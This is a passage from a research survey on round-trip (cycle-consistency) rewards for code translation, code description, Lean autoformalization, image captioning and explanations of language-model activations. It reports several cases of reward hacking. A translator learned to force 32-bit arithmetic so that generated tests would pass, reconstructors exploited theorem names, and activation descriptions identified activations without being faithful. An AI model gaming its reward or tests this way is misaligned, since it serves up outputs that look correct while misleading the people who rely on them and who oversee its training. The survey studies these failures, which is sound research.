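Rozière, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation*, traced some of TransCoder's errors to symbols that look the same in two languages but mean different things. One Java function prints a number in base two by repeatedly halving it with "x /= 2". For whole numbers in Java, this rounds down, so 5 becomes 2, then 1, then 0. TransCoder copied the line into Python, where the same symbol keeps the fraction, so the Python version prints more than a thousand numbers before it stops. Copying the line back into Java restores the original exactly,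 so the round trip cannot reveal the mistake.

Their remedy, TransCoder-ST, adds tests.

1. A program called EvoSuite generates unit tests for a Java function by recording what the function returns for various inputs.
2. To check the tests, the researchers plant small errors in the function and keep only the sets of tests that detect more than 90 percent of them.
3. Simple scripts convert the tests into C++ and Python.
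4. The model writes 20 translations of the function, and the first one that passes every test becomes a training pair.
5. The model trains on these pairs and then produces more.

The table gives the percentage of test functions translated correctly. The earlier models are TransCoder and an improved version of it, whichever did better.

| Direction | Best earlier model | With generated tests |
|---|---|---|
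| C++ → Java | 65.1 | 68.0 |
| Java → C++ | 79.8 | 84.6 |
| C++ → Python | 47.1 | 61.3 |
| Java → Python | 52.7 | 68.9 |
| Python → C++ | 32.6 | 56.7 |
| Python → Java | 45.7 | 58.2 |

Average accuracy rose from about 54 to 66 percent. The gain is a rough measure of what back-translation alone had missed. It was much larger for pairs that include Python, probably because more symbols have the same meaning in Java and C++ than in either language and Python. Part of the gain may come from the extra training, because the ablations do not include a model trained on the same translations without the filter. Test quality did matter, since dropping the 90 percent requirement in a simplified version of the system lowered average accuracy from 60.1 to 58.7 percent.

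A model can also get better at passing tests without producing the translations people want. When Rozière and colleagues alternated between generating a batch of pairs and training on it, the fourth round produced more passing translations than the third, but accuracy on the human-written test set fell from 63.1 to 59.4 percent. They attribute this to translations that are too literal. In Java, a factorial function that uses 32-bit integers returns 1,932,053,504 for 13, because the true answer, 6,227,020,800, does not fit. A programmer would normally write a Python version that returns the true answer. But a translation may have to return the wrong answer to pass EvoSuite's tests, and the model learned to do this by forcing Python to use 32-bit integers.

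### Round-trip correctness

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, used a round trip to test language models on code that has no human-written description. The forward model M receives a file and describes a few lines of it in plain language. The researchers delete those lines and put the description in their place, as a comment that begins with "TODO". The backward model M⁻¹ then writes new code to carry out the comment. The score is

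RTC(x) ≈ 1/(N_f × N_b) × Σ_y Σ_x̂ sim(x̂, x),

where x is the original code, y is one of N_f descriptions, and x̂ is one of N_b programs written from each description. With unit tests, sim is 1 if the file passes all of them with the new code and 0 otherwise. The experiments used three descriptions and one program for each. The same language model did both jobs.

A model can often guess missing code from the lines around it. To subtract this effect, Allamanis and colleagues also ran the backward model with an uninformative comment, "TODO: Implement." The difference between the two scores is the forward lift:

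lift = RTC(x) − average sim(x̂, x) with the uninformative comment.

The next table gives percentages on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The benchmark score is the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt from the human-written description. The fourth column is the round-trip score minus the lift.

| Model | Benchmark score | Round-trip score | Score without a description | Lift |
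|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 19.5 | 8.3 | 8.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 33.4 | 18.9 | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 46.3 | 31.7 | 11.0 | 20.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 63.4 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 75.6 | 40.2 | 9.8 | 30.4 |

Across seven models, the correlation between the benchmark and round-trip scores was 0.96, and it was the same on a set of data science problems. The lift measures how much of a round-trip score comes from the descriptions. Gemini Nano 2 got four fifths of its score without a description, presumably from each function's name and arguments.

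The method also works on ordinary software, provided it comes with tests. Allamanis and colleagues applied it to 5,961 pieces of code from 58 open-source Python projects and found that the same model did far better on some projects than on others. They first had to discard about 40 percent of the pieces they sampled, because deleting the code did not change the test results and any description of it would therefore have received a perfect score.

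The experiments on edits to existing code had no tests, so outputs were scored by comparing text. Gemini Pro reproduced 12.9 percent of edits exactly and Gemini Nano 2 reproduced 5.2 percent, but their BLEU scores were almost equal, at 73.7 and 72.3. An edit leaves most of the code the same, so even a model that changes nothing gets a high BLEU score.

A description that repeats the code also leads to a perfect round trip. Allamanis and colleagues consider such copying unlikely in models with ordinary training, but they warn that it could arise naturally if someone trained a model on the score. They limited descriptions to 128 characters, mainly so that wordier models would gain no advantage. The limit also prevents a model from copying long passages, but the pieces of code from open-source projects were 32 to 384 characters long, so the shortest would fit in full. The forward lift does not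 detect copying either, because a copied line is as informative as a description can be.

### A preserved bug and a line-by-line description

The following invented function should add up a shop's sales from day 1 through the day numbered "days", but it misses the last day because Python's "range" leaves out its upper limit.

```
def total_sales(sales, days):
    total = 0
    for day in range(1, days):
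        total = total + sales[day]
    return total
```

With sales of 10, 20 and 30 on the first three days, the function returns 30 instead of 60. Suppose a policy describes the function, a reconstructor rebuilds it from the description, and the reward is 1 if the rebuilt function gives the same output as the original.

| Description | Rebuilt function returns | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Add up sales from day 1 to the day before "days". | 30 | 1 |
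| Set total to 0. For each day from 1 up to but not including "days", add that day's sales to total. Return total. | 30 | 1 |
| Add up sales from day 1 through "days". | 60 | 0 |
| Add up sales from day 1 to the day before "days"; the last day is probably missing by mistake. | 30 or 60 | 1 or 0 |

The short, exact description earns the full reward with the bug intact. The line-by-line description does too, although it only repeats what a programmer could read in the code and leaves out why anyone would want the total. The note about the mistake is the most useful of the four to a programmer, but it may lead the reconstructor to fix the bug and lose the reward.

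A project's own tests would give a different result. If the project passes its tests despite the bug, those tests probably never check the last day. The corrected function would then pass too, and all four descriptions would earn the full reward.

In practice the line-by-line description may even have an advantage, because it leaves the reconstructor less to decide. Gemini Pro already wrote such descriptions without being trained on the score. Allamanis and colleagues print one that states what happens to each variable. They call it formulaic and unnatural, and report that such descriptions are more common for short pieces of code. A length limit discourages them but also leaves less room to mention the bug.

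Starting from a human description does not necessarily solve the problem. IdentityChain, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares code written from a human description with code written from a model's summary of the previous code, as *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2024) explains. *InverseCoder* (2024) uses a similar test and treats the model's first program as the correct answer. If that program contains the off-by-one error, the test counts a faithful summary and a second program with the same error as a success. Min and colleagues accordingly present self-consistency as a different quality from accuracy.

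Finding the bug requires comparing the description with what the function was meant to do. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Comprehension then Auditing for Unsupervised LLM Evaluation*, do this with two model calls. One explains the code, and the other checks the explanation against the original task. They tried five explanation prompts with GPT-4o-mini. On Python problems from HumanEval, the best prompt led to the right verdict on 71.5 percent of programs and the worst on 61.0 percent. On a harder collection of faulty programs, even the best prompt did no better than chance, at 49.3 percent. The method also needs a statement of the task, which much existing code lacks.

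### Checking code against a specification

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2023) added a formal specification, which states in logic what a program must do. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the specification would require that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. The programming language Dafny can prove that code meets such a specification, but the proof is little help if the specification is too weak. Without the first requirement, for example, a function that always returned a huge number could meet the specification.

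Clover runs six checks on a program, comparing each pair among its code, specification and plain-language description in both directions. In one check, Dafny verifies that the code meets the specification. In each of the other five, GPT-4 rebuilds one of the three from another, and Clover compares the rebuilt version with the original. It compares code by running it on five inputs, specifications by formal proof, and descriptions by asking GPT-4 whether they mean the same thing. A program passes only if all six checks succeed.

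The researchers wrote 60 textbook programs and four faulty versions of each, all of which Dafny alone would have accepted. With up to ten attempts at each check, Clover accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs and none of the 240 faulty ones. It also found six errors in an existing collection of programs.

The formal comparison was much stricter than GPT-4's comparison of descriptions. In 60 of the faulty versions, the specification was too weak for the description. GPT-4 rejected only 13 of these when it wrote a new description from the weak specification and compared it with the original. The formal check, in which GPT-4 wrote a new specification from the description and Dafny compared the two specifications, rejected all 60. It also rejected 7 of the 60 correct programs, mostly because GPT-4 made mistakes in Dafny's syntax.

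Sun and colleagues left out cases where the code, specification and description are all wrong in the same way, since that amounts to a correct version of some other program. The sales function would pass all six checks if its specification and description also stopped one day before "days". A policy trained on Clover's verdict would also get far more than ten attempts to find something that passes, and no one has shown that the error rate would stay at zero.

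### Training on descriptions of code

Most reinforcement learning for code does not use a round trip. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), researchers usually reward code translation by running tests, and code description by comparing it with a human-written reference. A round trip allows training on code that has no such reference.

*BatCoder* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained one model both to describe code and to write it. The model writes eight descriptions of a function, then one program from each. Each program's reward is its similarity to the original, from 0 to 1, based on a graph of how the parts of each program depend on one another. The programs are not run, so one with a small but fatal change could still score high. Each description earns the same reward as its program, multiplied by 1 if it follows the required format, 0.5 if it follows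 the format but adds surplus text, and 0 if it doesn't follow the format.

The required format includes a plain-language summary, a usage example and the line giving the function's name and arguments. Xu and colleagues dropped the KL penalty because it held back learning too much. That leaves only the format rule and the model's earlier training to keep the descriptions ordinary as the policy and reconstructor learn together.

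The 7-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score rose from 81.7 to 83.5 percent, or three more problems out of 164. On the same kind of problem translated into other programming languages, its score rose from 34.4 to 39.0 percent in Go and from 3.1 to 13.0 percent in Ruby. A 3-billion-parameter model rose from 0 to 10.6 percent in Ruby. It had solved 73.8 percent of the Python problems before training, so it may have scored zero in Ruby partly because it answered in the wrong format. Training could have taught it the right format, since the training descriptions end with the opening line of a function, much like the test problems.

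In an ablation with the smaller model on Ruby, ordinary supervised training on the untrained model's descriptions reached 6.2 percent, and rewarding only the programs reached 1.9 percent. Training the descriptions thus helped the model learn to write code. The model also kept or improved its ability to follow human-written problem statements, which is some evidence against a private code in its descriptions.

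It is less clear whether the descriptions got better for people, because Xu and colleagues give only one example, a Ruby function that logs a user in during a test. They report that the untrained model described it in general terms. The trained model wrote that the function simulates a user signing in, then listed every step, from visiting the login page to filling in the email and password and clicking the button. Where the format calls for an example result, it listed the steps again. The trained model's description includes the purpose, but training mostly added line-by-line narration.

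Round trips can also select training data instead of serving as a reward. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) used a round trip between descriptions and code in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, when selecting 3,100 examples for reinforcement learning. The paper includes a theorem that, under an assumption about how the two models behave, a perfect round trip implies that both directions are correct. The theorem needs this assumption because a consistent swap, like the weekday one, also gives a perfect round trip.

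### Turning mathematics into formal statements

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. To use it on an ordinary theorem, someone must first translate the theorem's statement into Lean. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof will prove a different statement. The round trip here starts and ends in English, so running programs cannot determine whether the rebuilt statement matches the original.

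Shebzukhov (2026), in *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model to translate English statements into Lean for a Stanford course project. The policy and a separate reconstructor first had supervised training on pairs of English and Lean statements. Shebzukhov then froze the reconstructor and trained the policy with GRPO, using eight samples per statement and a KL penalty of 0.04. The reward was the similarity between the embeddings of the original and rebuilt English, and it included no check by Lean.

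The average score rose from 0.513 to 0.669 on statements like those in training, and from 0.422 to 0.561 on problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. These scores use the same reconstructor and similarity measure as the reward. They do not show whether the Lean statements became more accurate, and the printed examples suggest that many did not.

Before reinforcement learning, the policy wrote a Lean theorem stating that every nonnegative integer k equals a² + b² − c² for some positive integers a < b < c, named it "prove", and scored 0.718. Afterward it wrote the same mathematics, named the theorem "prove_for_every_nonnegative_integer_k", and scored 1.000. A theorem's name doesn't affect its meaning in Lean, but the reconstructor had used the name to recover the opening words of the problem. Another statement's score rose from 0.311 to 0.923 when only its name changed.

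The longer names also seem to have led the reconstructor to write in English. Before reinforcement learning, it returned Lean code instead in all nine printed examples, with scores from 0.09 to 0.72. Afterward, it returned English in seven of the nine, with scores from 0.79 to 1.00. Shebzukhov chose the examples by hand, so the proportions may not be typical, but returning Lean code less often could explain much of the average gain.

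The Lean version also contains an error, despite its perfect score. The policy declared a, b and c as natural numbers, and when subtracting natural numbers, Lean replaces any negative result with 0. For k = 0, the original problem requires numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, but 1, 2 and 3 satisfy the Lean version.

A Putnam problem lost far more. It gives positive integers with a + c ≤ 1982 and a/b + c/d < 1, and asks for a proof that

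1 − a/b − c/d > 1/1983³.

The policy again used natural numbers, and Lean rounds their quotients down. Both fractions on the left and the one on the right become 0, so the statement reduces to 1 > 0. The statement scored 0.988 because the reconstructor turned the quotients back into ordinary fractions. The version from before reinforcement learning had the same flaw and scored 0.590.

In a third case, the policy had to state that the area of a right triangle with integer sides, ½ab, is never a perfect square. It wrote "1/2" as a division of integers, which Lean rounds to 0. The resulting statement, that 0 is not a perfect square, is false, but it scored 0.952. The collection's reference version contains the same mistake, so supervised training can teach it too.

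Shebzukhov calls it reward hacking when the reconstructor repeats the original problem word for word regardless of the quality of the Lean. After supervised training alone, a larger, 9-billion-parameter version averaged 0.585, more than the smaller model at the same stage. But in the printed examples, it discussed the problem in English instead of writing Lean, which gave the reconstructor plenty of information about the original. This is the same weakness that let untranslated words score well in round-trip translation.

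Replacing every theorem name with a neutral one before reconstruction would close one of these channels, much as added noise did for CycleGAN. Requiring the output to compile would rule out English prose but would not catch the Putnam error, since "1 > 0" is valid Lean.

Other systems skip the return trip and check the Lean statement directly against the original problem. *FormaRL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 only if the statement compiles and a language model judges that, with comments removed, it matches the problem. Neither check alone was reliable enough. *ReForm* (2025) trains a model to compare its own statement with the problem and revise it when they disagree. Both methods depend on a model's judgment of meaning, but that model sees the problem and the Lean statement side by side, so it might detect that a fraction has become zero.

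## Image captioning: the redrawn image as reward, 2023 to 2026

Computers have good ways of comparing two pictures, but judging whether a caption fits a picture is harder. If an image generator redraws the picture from the caption, a computer can judge the caption by comparing the redrawn picture with the original.

*Leveraging Unpaired Data for Vision-Language Generative Models via Cycle Consistency* (Li, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) used this round trip to train ITIT, a model that both writes captions and draws images. Half of each training batch was captioned images, from a collection of about 3 million, and the other half was images without captions and texts without images. Given only an image, ITIT writes a caption, hides part of the image, and restores the hidden part from the caption and the visible part. Given only a text, it draws an image and tries to recover the text from it.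 Both directions are trained together, with approximate gradients passing through the choice of words and image tokens, and the captioned images keep the training grounded in real pairs.

The table compares versions of the smallest model. CIDEr measures how closely captions match human ones, and FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so a lower FID is better.

| Training | CIDEr | FID |
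|---|---|---|
| Captioned images only | 23.5 | 15.7 |
| Plus separate practice on unpaired texts and images | 28.5 | 15.6 |
| Plus machine-made pairs from the unpaired data | 30.5 | 14.5 |
| Plus gradients through the whole round trip | 31.1 | 14.3 |

ITIT generates an image from a real text, then learns to write that text from the image. These machine-made pairs are the image version of back-translation. Of the 7.6-point gain in CIDEr, 5.0 points came from training on texts and images separately, 2.0 from the machine-made pairs, and only 0.6 from training through the complete round trip.

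Round-trip training also helped keep details consistent. When Li and colleagues passed "a blue teddy bear on a bed" from text to image and back several times, the bear stayed blue. A version of the model trained without the round trip lost the color after one pass.

### Preferences from redrawn images

By 2025, many models could write detailed captions, and researchers used round trips to judge which captions were better. Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of such judgments in *Cycle Consistency as Reward*.

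1. Eleven captioning models each describe a photograph.
2. Stable Diffusion 3 draws a picture from each caption.
3. DreamSim measures how closely each picture resembles the photograph.
4. In every pair of captions, the one with the higher score counts as preferred.

Bahng and colleagues compared eleven captions for each photograph, which gives 55 pairs. After removing duplicates and near ties, they kept 398,000 pairs from about 7,600 photographs. They included older models that write short or false captions so that the dataset would contain many bad examples. They added 468,000 pairs from the opposite direction, in which four image generators draw pictures from the same text and a captioning model describes each picture. In each pair, the preferred picture is the one whose description is closer to the original text. The two sets together contain 866,000 comparisons, none of them labeled by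 a person.

Bahng and colleagues report the scores of captions for one photograph of a snowy street. The best caption, from a model with 2 billion parameters, scored 0.64. Captions from larger versions of the same model, with 26 and 40 billion parameters, scored 0.53 and 0.55. The caption "a snowy street with people walking" scored 0.59, higher than seven much longer ones. Another caption that scored 0.59 placed the scene at a "Winter Wonderland in Lake Geneva, Switzerland".

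The researchers then trained a reward model called CycleReward. It takes an image x and a caption y and returns a single number r(x, y). For a preferred caption y₁ and a rejected caption y₂, training minimizes

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ converts the difference between the two numbers into a probability. If the model rates both captions equally, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If it rates the preferred caption 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Once trained, the model can score a caption without drawing anything.

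The next table shows how often each method agreed with two datasets that Bahng and colleagues use as records of human preferences between detailed captions. Random guessing would agree 50 percent of the time.

| Method | RLHF-V | POVID |
|---|---|---|
| Raw round-trip score | 58.6% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 61.3% | 60.0% |
| CycleReward, caption pairs only | 63.9% | 65.6% |
| CycleReward, image pairs only | 57.1% | 78.2% |
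| CycleReward, both kinds | 66.5% | 63.8% |

The raw score is only 9 to 11 points better than guessing. CycleReward usually does better, but its three versions rank in opposite orders on the two collections, so an advantage on one is little evidence of an advantage on the other.

There is a theoretical reason to train on both kinds of pairs. If the two round-trip scores were exact log probabilities, their sum would be

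log p(x|y) + log p(y|x).

For a given photograph, log p(x|y) favors captions that identify it, while log p(y|x) favors captions that someone would plausibly write for it. Adding the second term would keep the captioner close to plausible captions, much like a KL penalty toward a reference model that can see the photograph. The mixed results in the table neither support nor rule out this benefit.

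### Why the reward model beats its own labels

CycleReward was trained on labels derived from the raw score, yet it agrees with people more often than that score does. This can happen when many of the errors in the labels are random. If the raw score is wrong about which caption is better in a random 30 percent of pairs, a network cannot predict which labels are wrong, so the best it can do is learn the rule behind the other 70 percent. It would then agree with its training labels 70 percent of the time and choose the better caption every time.

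One source of randomness is the image generator, which draws a different picture from each random seed. The researchers averaged the raw score over several pictures per caption, but the gains tapered off at about five pictures, and the averaged score was never as accurate as the reward model.

Errors can also come from comparing pictures. Given the text "a red bird is next to a blue berry", the generator drew exactly that, but the drawing looked more like a photograph of a blue bird than like the correct photograph of a red one, so the raw score was higher for the blue bird. CycleReward compares the text with each photograph directly, and it scored the correct photograph higher. It also started from BLIP, a model already trained on images with text, so some of what it learned about word meanings did not come from the round trip.

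Bahng and colleagues' model was also more accurate when trained on pairs of captions than when trained to predict exact scores, at 58.0 percent versus 41.9 percent on a test of detailed captions. A cluttered photograph is hard to redraw from any caption, so exact scores partly reflect the photograph. Comparing two captions of the same photograph removes most of that effect. With only 1,000 photographs, accuracy was 52.9 percent, which fits the idea that errors average out over many examples.

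Averaging does not remove consistent errors. If the generator always draws chickens for "guinea fowl", the labels will all be wrong in the same way, and the reward model will learn the mistake.

### Choosing and training captions with CycleReward

Bahng and colleagues had one model write 250 captions for each image and used CycleReward to pick the best. This raised scores on two benchmarks that measure both correctness and detail more than picking with other automatic measures did. Picking with VQAScore, one of those other measures, gave captions with fewer errors but much less detail.

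They also used the caption pairs to train the model Qwen-VL-Chat with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred outputs more probable relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. For comparison, they trained the same model on VLFeedback, a dataset of similar size with preference labels from GPT-4V.

| Test | Before | Round-trip pairs | GPT-4V pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
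| DeCapBench (detailed captions) | 26.5 | 30.6 | 28.0 |
| LLaVA-W detailed captions | 61.7 | 70.0 | 69.2 |
| LLaVA-W conversation | 73.1 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| LLaVA-W reasoning | 83.7 | 84.6 | 89.5 |
| MMHal (hallucination, higher is better) | 2.99 | 3.11 | 3.32 |

Training on the round-trip pairs improved every score, even though the pairs contain only captions. It led to higher captioning scores than training on GPT-4V's judgments from VLFeedback, but lower scores on everything else, including two further tests of perception and cognition. VLFeedback also covers conversation and reasoning, so its advantage outside captioning may come from its wider range of tasks rather than better labels.

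Reconstruction mistakes led to some plainly wrong preferences. In one pair, "Broccoli soup" beat "Two bowls of soup with broccoli and a spoon on a napkin" because Stable Diffusion 3 drew the longer caption incorrectly. In the text-to-image direction, a faithful picture lost because the captioning model described details that did not match the original text.

### Training on the score itself

CycleCap, a method from Krestenitis and colleagues, trains the captioning model with GRPO, using the DreamSim score of each redrawn image as the reward. This removes the need for the preference dataset and the reward model. They trained on about 83,000 photographs of everyday scenes, without captions, in a single pass. Training took 270 GPU-hours for the smallest model and 430 for the largest.

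Four benchmarks measured the results. CompreCap checks whether a caption covers the objects in an image and gets their attributes and relations right. CAPability checks nine aspects, such as color, number and style. CapsBench contains yes-or-no questions that a reader must answer from the caption. MMHal contains difficult questions about images and scores the model's answers from 0 to 6.

| Model | CompreCap | CAPability | CapsBench | MMHal |
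|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 60.2 → 62.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 | 71.9 → 73.4 | 3.29 → 3.36 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 59.4 → 62.1 | 69.2 → 71.0 | 69.7 → 72.1 | 3.63 → 3.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 59.2 → 62.4 | 68.7 → 71.5 | 69.5 → 73.6 | 3.78 → 4.09 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 61.7 → 63.1 | 70.5 → 73.0 | 74.2 → 76.4 | 3.85 → 4.02 |

Every score rose, but mostly by only 1 to 4 points on the captioning tests. The largest model improved further, to 77.3 on CapsBench and 73.7 on CAPability, when FLUX.1-dev replaced Stable Diffusion 3 as the generator. This suggests that a better generator gives a more useful reward.

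CycleCap also beat DPO on the pairs from Bahng and colleagues, by 2.1 points on CapsBench and 2.4 on CAPability, but the two runs used very different numbers of photographs. When Krestenitis and colleagues trained both methods on the same set of about 7,000 photographs, with eight captions or eight pairs for each, the advantage shrank to 0.1 and 0.8 points. Much of CycleCap's lead seems to come from training on more photographs, which is easy when the photographs don't need captions or preference labels.

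The choice of similarity measure could turn these gains into losses. When Krestenitis and colleagues replaced DreamSim with LPIPS and changed nothing else in the method, Qwen2-VL-2B's CapsBench score fell from 69.70 to 64.05 and its MMHal score from 3.63 to 3.49. With LPIPS, training rewarded captions whose redrawn images matched the original's structure, and those captions gave readers less of the information they needed.

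CompreCap would not have revealed the problem, because its overall score rose slightly under LPIPS, from 59.35 to 59.70. Object coverage rose from 73.1 to 74.2, while the accuracy of attribute descriptions fell slightly, from 2.72 to 2.68 out of 5. A list of objects in roughly the right places may be enough to reproduce an image's structure, even if the colors and materials are wrong.

### One model for captioning and drawing

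*Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of training to UniWorld and Janus-Pro, models that can describe and generate images. The reward compares CLIP's representations of the original and redrawn images.

For UniWorld, the similarity between original and redrawn images rose from 79.0 to 86.1, and the score on a test of drawing from text rose from 84 to 89. Its scores for understanding images barely changed, going from 83.5 to 84.8 on one general test and from 58.6 to 58.2 on another. Yan and colleagues suggest that poor redrawings penalize the captioner for mistakes it did not make.

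They report much larger gains in fine visual perception. Accuracy rose from 5 to 45 percent in detecting small objects and from 15 to 75 percent in recognizing the same person in different pictures. However, random guessing would score 27 and 26 percent on these tasks, so the model started far below chance. It may have been giving answers in the wrong form, which training could have fixed without improving its perception.

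Four commercial language models also judged the captions. On average, they preferred the trained model's captions to those of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model it started from, in 76 percent of comparisons. Their judgments varied widely when the trained model's captions were compared with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o itself preferred the trained model's captions 89 percent of the time, while o4-mini preferred them only 21 percent.

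In the UniWorld version, the image generator receives the captioner's last internal state, converted into a form it can use, rather than only the caption's words. This state can contain details of the photograph that the caption never mentions, much as Wang and Lee's compressor stored information in its word probabilities. A good redrawing is therefore weak evidence that the caption is good. Janus-Pro avoids this leak by drawing from the caption, but the same network writes the caption and draws the image, so the policy and the reconstructor change together.

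*ReasonUni* (2026) changes how such a model learns from chance variation in its drawings by having it write several descriptions and draw several images from each. The average reward for a description's images trains the writing, and differences among those images train the drawing. Suppose the images from one description score 0.7 and 0.7, and those from another score 0.9 and 0.3. The writing step favors the first description because its average is 0.7 rather than 0.6, even though the second produced the best single image. CycleCap draws only one image per caption, with a fixed seed, so a caption can outscore others because it happens to suit that seed.

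*ReasonUni* also compares images without converting them to pixels. It averages the vectors that represent the parts of each image and measures how similar the two averages are. This saves computation, but averaging discards much of the information about where things are, so the reward may hardly change if two objects trade places.

### What a picture cannot check

Comparing a redrawn image with the original tests only the parts of a caption that change how the picture looks. The snowy street would probably look much the same if the caption had named a town in Austria instead of Lake Geneva. Events and causes are also hard to check this way. A crowd cheering outside a courthouse might be reacting to a verdict or a football match, and the redrawn crowd could look the same whichever one the caption names. One of CycleCap's captions describes a man in a red suit on a city street as possibly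 "a villain or a charismatic leader". If both descriptions produce a similar man, the reward doesn't discourage the guess.

Famous characters are an exception. CycleCap raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score for identifying characters from 54.8 to 58.7 with Stable Diffusion 3, and to 62.7 with FLUX.1-dev. The generators have presumably learned what these characters look like, so a correct name in the caption improves the redrawn image. A private person's name would not help, because the generator has not learned what that person looks like.

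The reward for transcribing small text depends on whether the generator can draw legible letters. In the dataset behind CycleReward, the caption "a crowded street with neon lights" led to a better redrawing than a long caption that correctly read the sign "DEJA VU". Yan and colleagues found that round-trip training lowered their model's accuracy in reading text from 75.0 to 68.8 percent, and in understanding documents from 70.0 to 58.4 percent. A redrawn document can look much like the original even if all its words are wrong. However, CycleCap's score for reading text on CAPability rose slightly, from 97.0 to 97.9. CycleCap's training prompt specifically asks for any visible text.

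Counting scores rose from 60.7 to 65.1 under CycleCap but remained far below the color score of 90.4. Part of the difficulty is that when a generator draws the wrong number of objects, a caption with the correct count may earn no more reward than one with an error. On a set of difficult prompts, the model that Yan and colleagues trained drew the requested number of objects 52.5 percent of the time, and the best competing model did so 60 percent of the time.

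The reward also gives little weight to backgrounds. Bahng and colleagues note that DreamSim often scores images with similar foregrounds as more alike than images with similar backgrounds. A caption that describes a horse well can therefore score highly even if it gets the trees behind the horse wrong.

### Captions written for an image generator

During training, CycleCap prompts the captioning model for a caption from which a text-to-image model could recreate the image. The caption is supposed to cover the colors, materials and poses of the main objects, the layout, the lighting, the camera angle and the background textures. These details help an image generator, but many readers have no use for most of them. A newspaper reader looking at a photograph of a politician wants to know who it is and what is happening.

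The captions that Krestenitis and colleagues print for a photograph of a snorkeler show the difference. The untrained model used about 90 words, and the trained one about 260. Some of the added details could help with redrawing the image, such as the direction in which the snorkeler is swimming and the white and brown areas of the coral. The trained model also added comments that couldn't help, such as that the fish contribute to the reef's biodiversity and that the snorkeler highlights "the connection between humans and the natural world". It also dropped the detail that the wetsuit covers the whole body.

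Empty remarks can remain in captions because the reward has no length penalty. If a sentence doesn't change the redrawn image, removing it doesn't raise the reward. The KL penalty then favors keeping the sentence if the original model often ended its captions that way.

This example is not typical in length. On CompreCap, the average caption stayed at 385 tokens for Qwen2-VL-7B and fell from 209 to 203 for Qwen2-VL-2B. Only Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote noticeably longer captions, with the average rising from 176 to 199. Krestenitis and colleagues conclude that longer captions alone do not explain the improvements. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, however, caption length and reward rose together throughout training, which they interpret as the model describing more and more of the image. Models that already write hundreds of tokens may have less to gain from writing more.

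Captions this long may exceed the generator's input limit. Bahng and colleagues give Stable Diffusion 3's limit as 77 tokens and cut their captions there, often in the middle of a sentence. If CycleCap's generator ignored everything after the same point, four fifths of a 385-token caption would have no effect on the redrawn image. False statements in the ignored part would not lower the reward, and training could reinforce them. GRPO gives every token in a caption the same advantage, so an accurate opening can make an invented ending more probable too.

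The benchmarks are not well suited to catching such additions. CapsBench penalizes a false statement only if one of its questions depends on it, CompreCap gives higher scores to captions that cover more objects, and MMHal tests answers to questions, not captions. Adding true details can therefore raise a score, and adding false ones often does not lower it, much as with the reward. Krestenitis and colleagues highlight hallucinated phrases in some of their sample captions, but finding them required comparing each caption with the original photograph.

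## Explaining a model's activations in words, 2026

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). These lists, called activations, hold the information the model has computed so far about the text and what may come next. People can't read activations, so they can't check a description of them as they would check a caption against a photograph. They also can't write the correct descriptions that ordinary supervised training would need.

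*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public summary by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says the reason for using a round trip is that nobody can grade an explanation directly. A round trip requires only activations, and a model can produce as many of those as anyone wants.

Earlier tools solved only part of the problem. Sparse autoencoders split an activation into a weighted sum of learned patterns, called features, but someone still has to work out what each feature means. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about an activation. They learn from cases where the surrounding text supplies the answer, such as a conversation that began with an instruction to discuss quantum mechanics. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) points out that such training covers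 only facts researchers already know how to obtain.

### Two independent inventions

Chalnev and a team at Anthropic arrived at the round trip independently, according to Fraser-Taliente et al. and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The Anthropic team also credits Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed a design they called a Consistency Lens in 2023 but did not build it.

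Chalnev's version, cycle-consistent activation oracles, describes activations from a middle layer of the open model Qwen3-8B. One fine-tuned copy of the model writes a description of up to 128 tokens, and another turns the description back into an activation. After a supervised warm start on about 50,000 examples, GRPO trains the first copy for 4,000 steps, with four descriptions per activation and a KL penalty. The reward is the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations, which measures how closely they point in the same direction.

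To test the result, Chalnev rebuilt 1,000 activations from their descriptions and found that 95.7 percent were closest to their own originals. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites it as the earliest evidence that the objective can identify activations without describing them. Identifying one activation in 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, which a false description can contain. For example, one description for a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob had Sarah giving away marbles.

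Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes, simple classifiers each trained to read one fact from an activation. The probes did better in all six comparisons, so the activations held information that the descriptions left out. From a single activation, a probe identified the gender of a biography's subject 81 percent of the time, while a language model reading the description was right 61 percent of the time. On sums with two-digit answers, none of the 50 descriptions gave the right answer, but a probe identified the answer's first digit every time.

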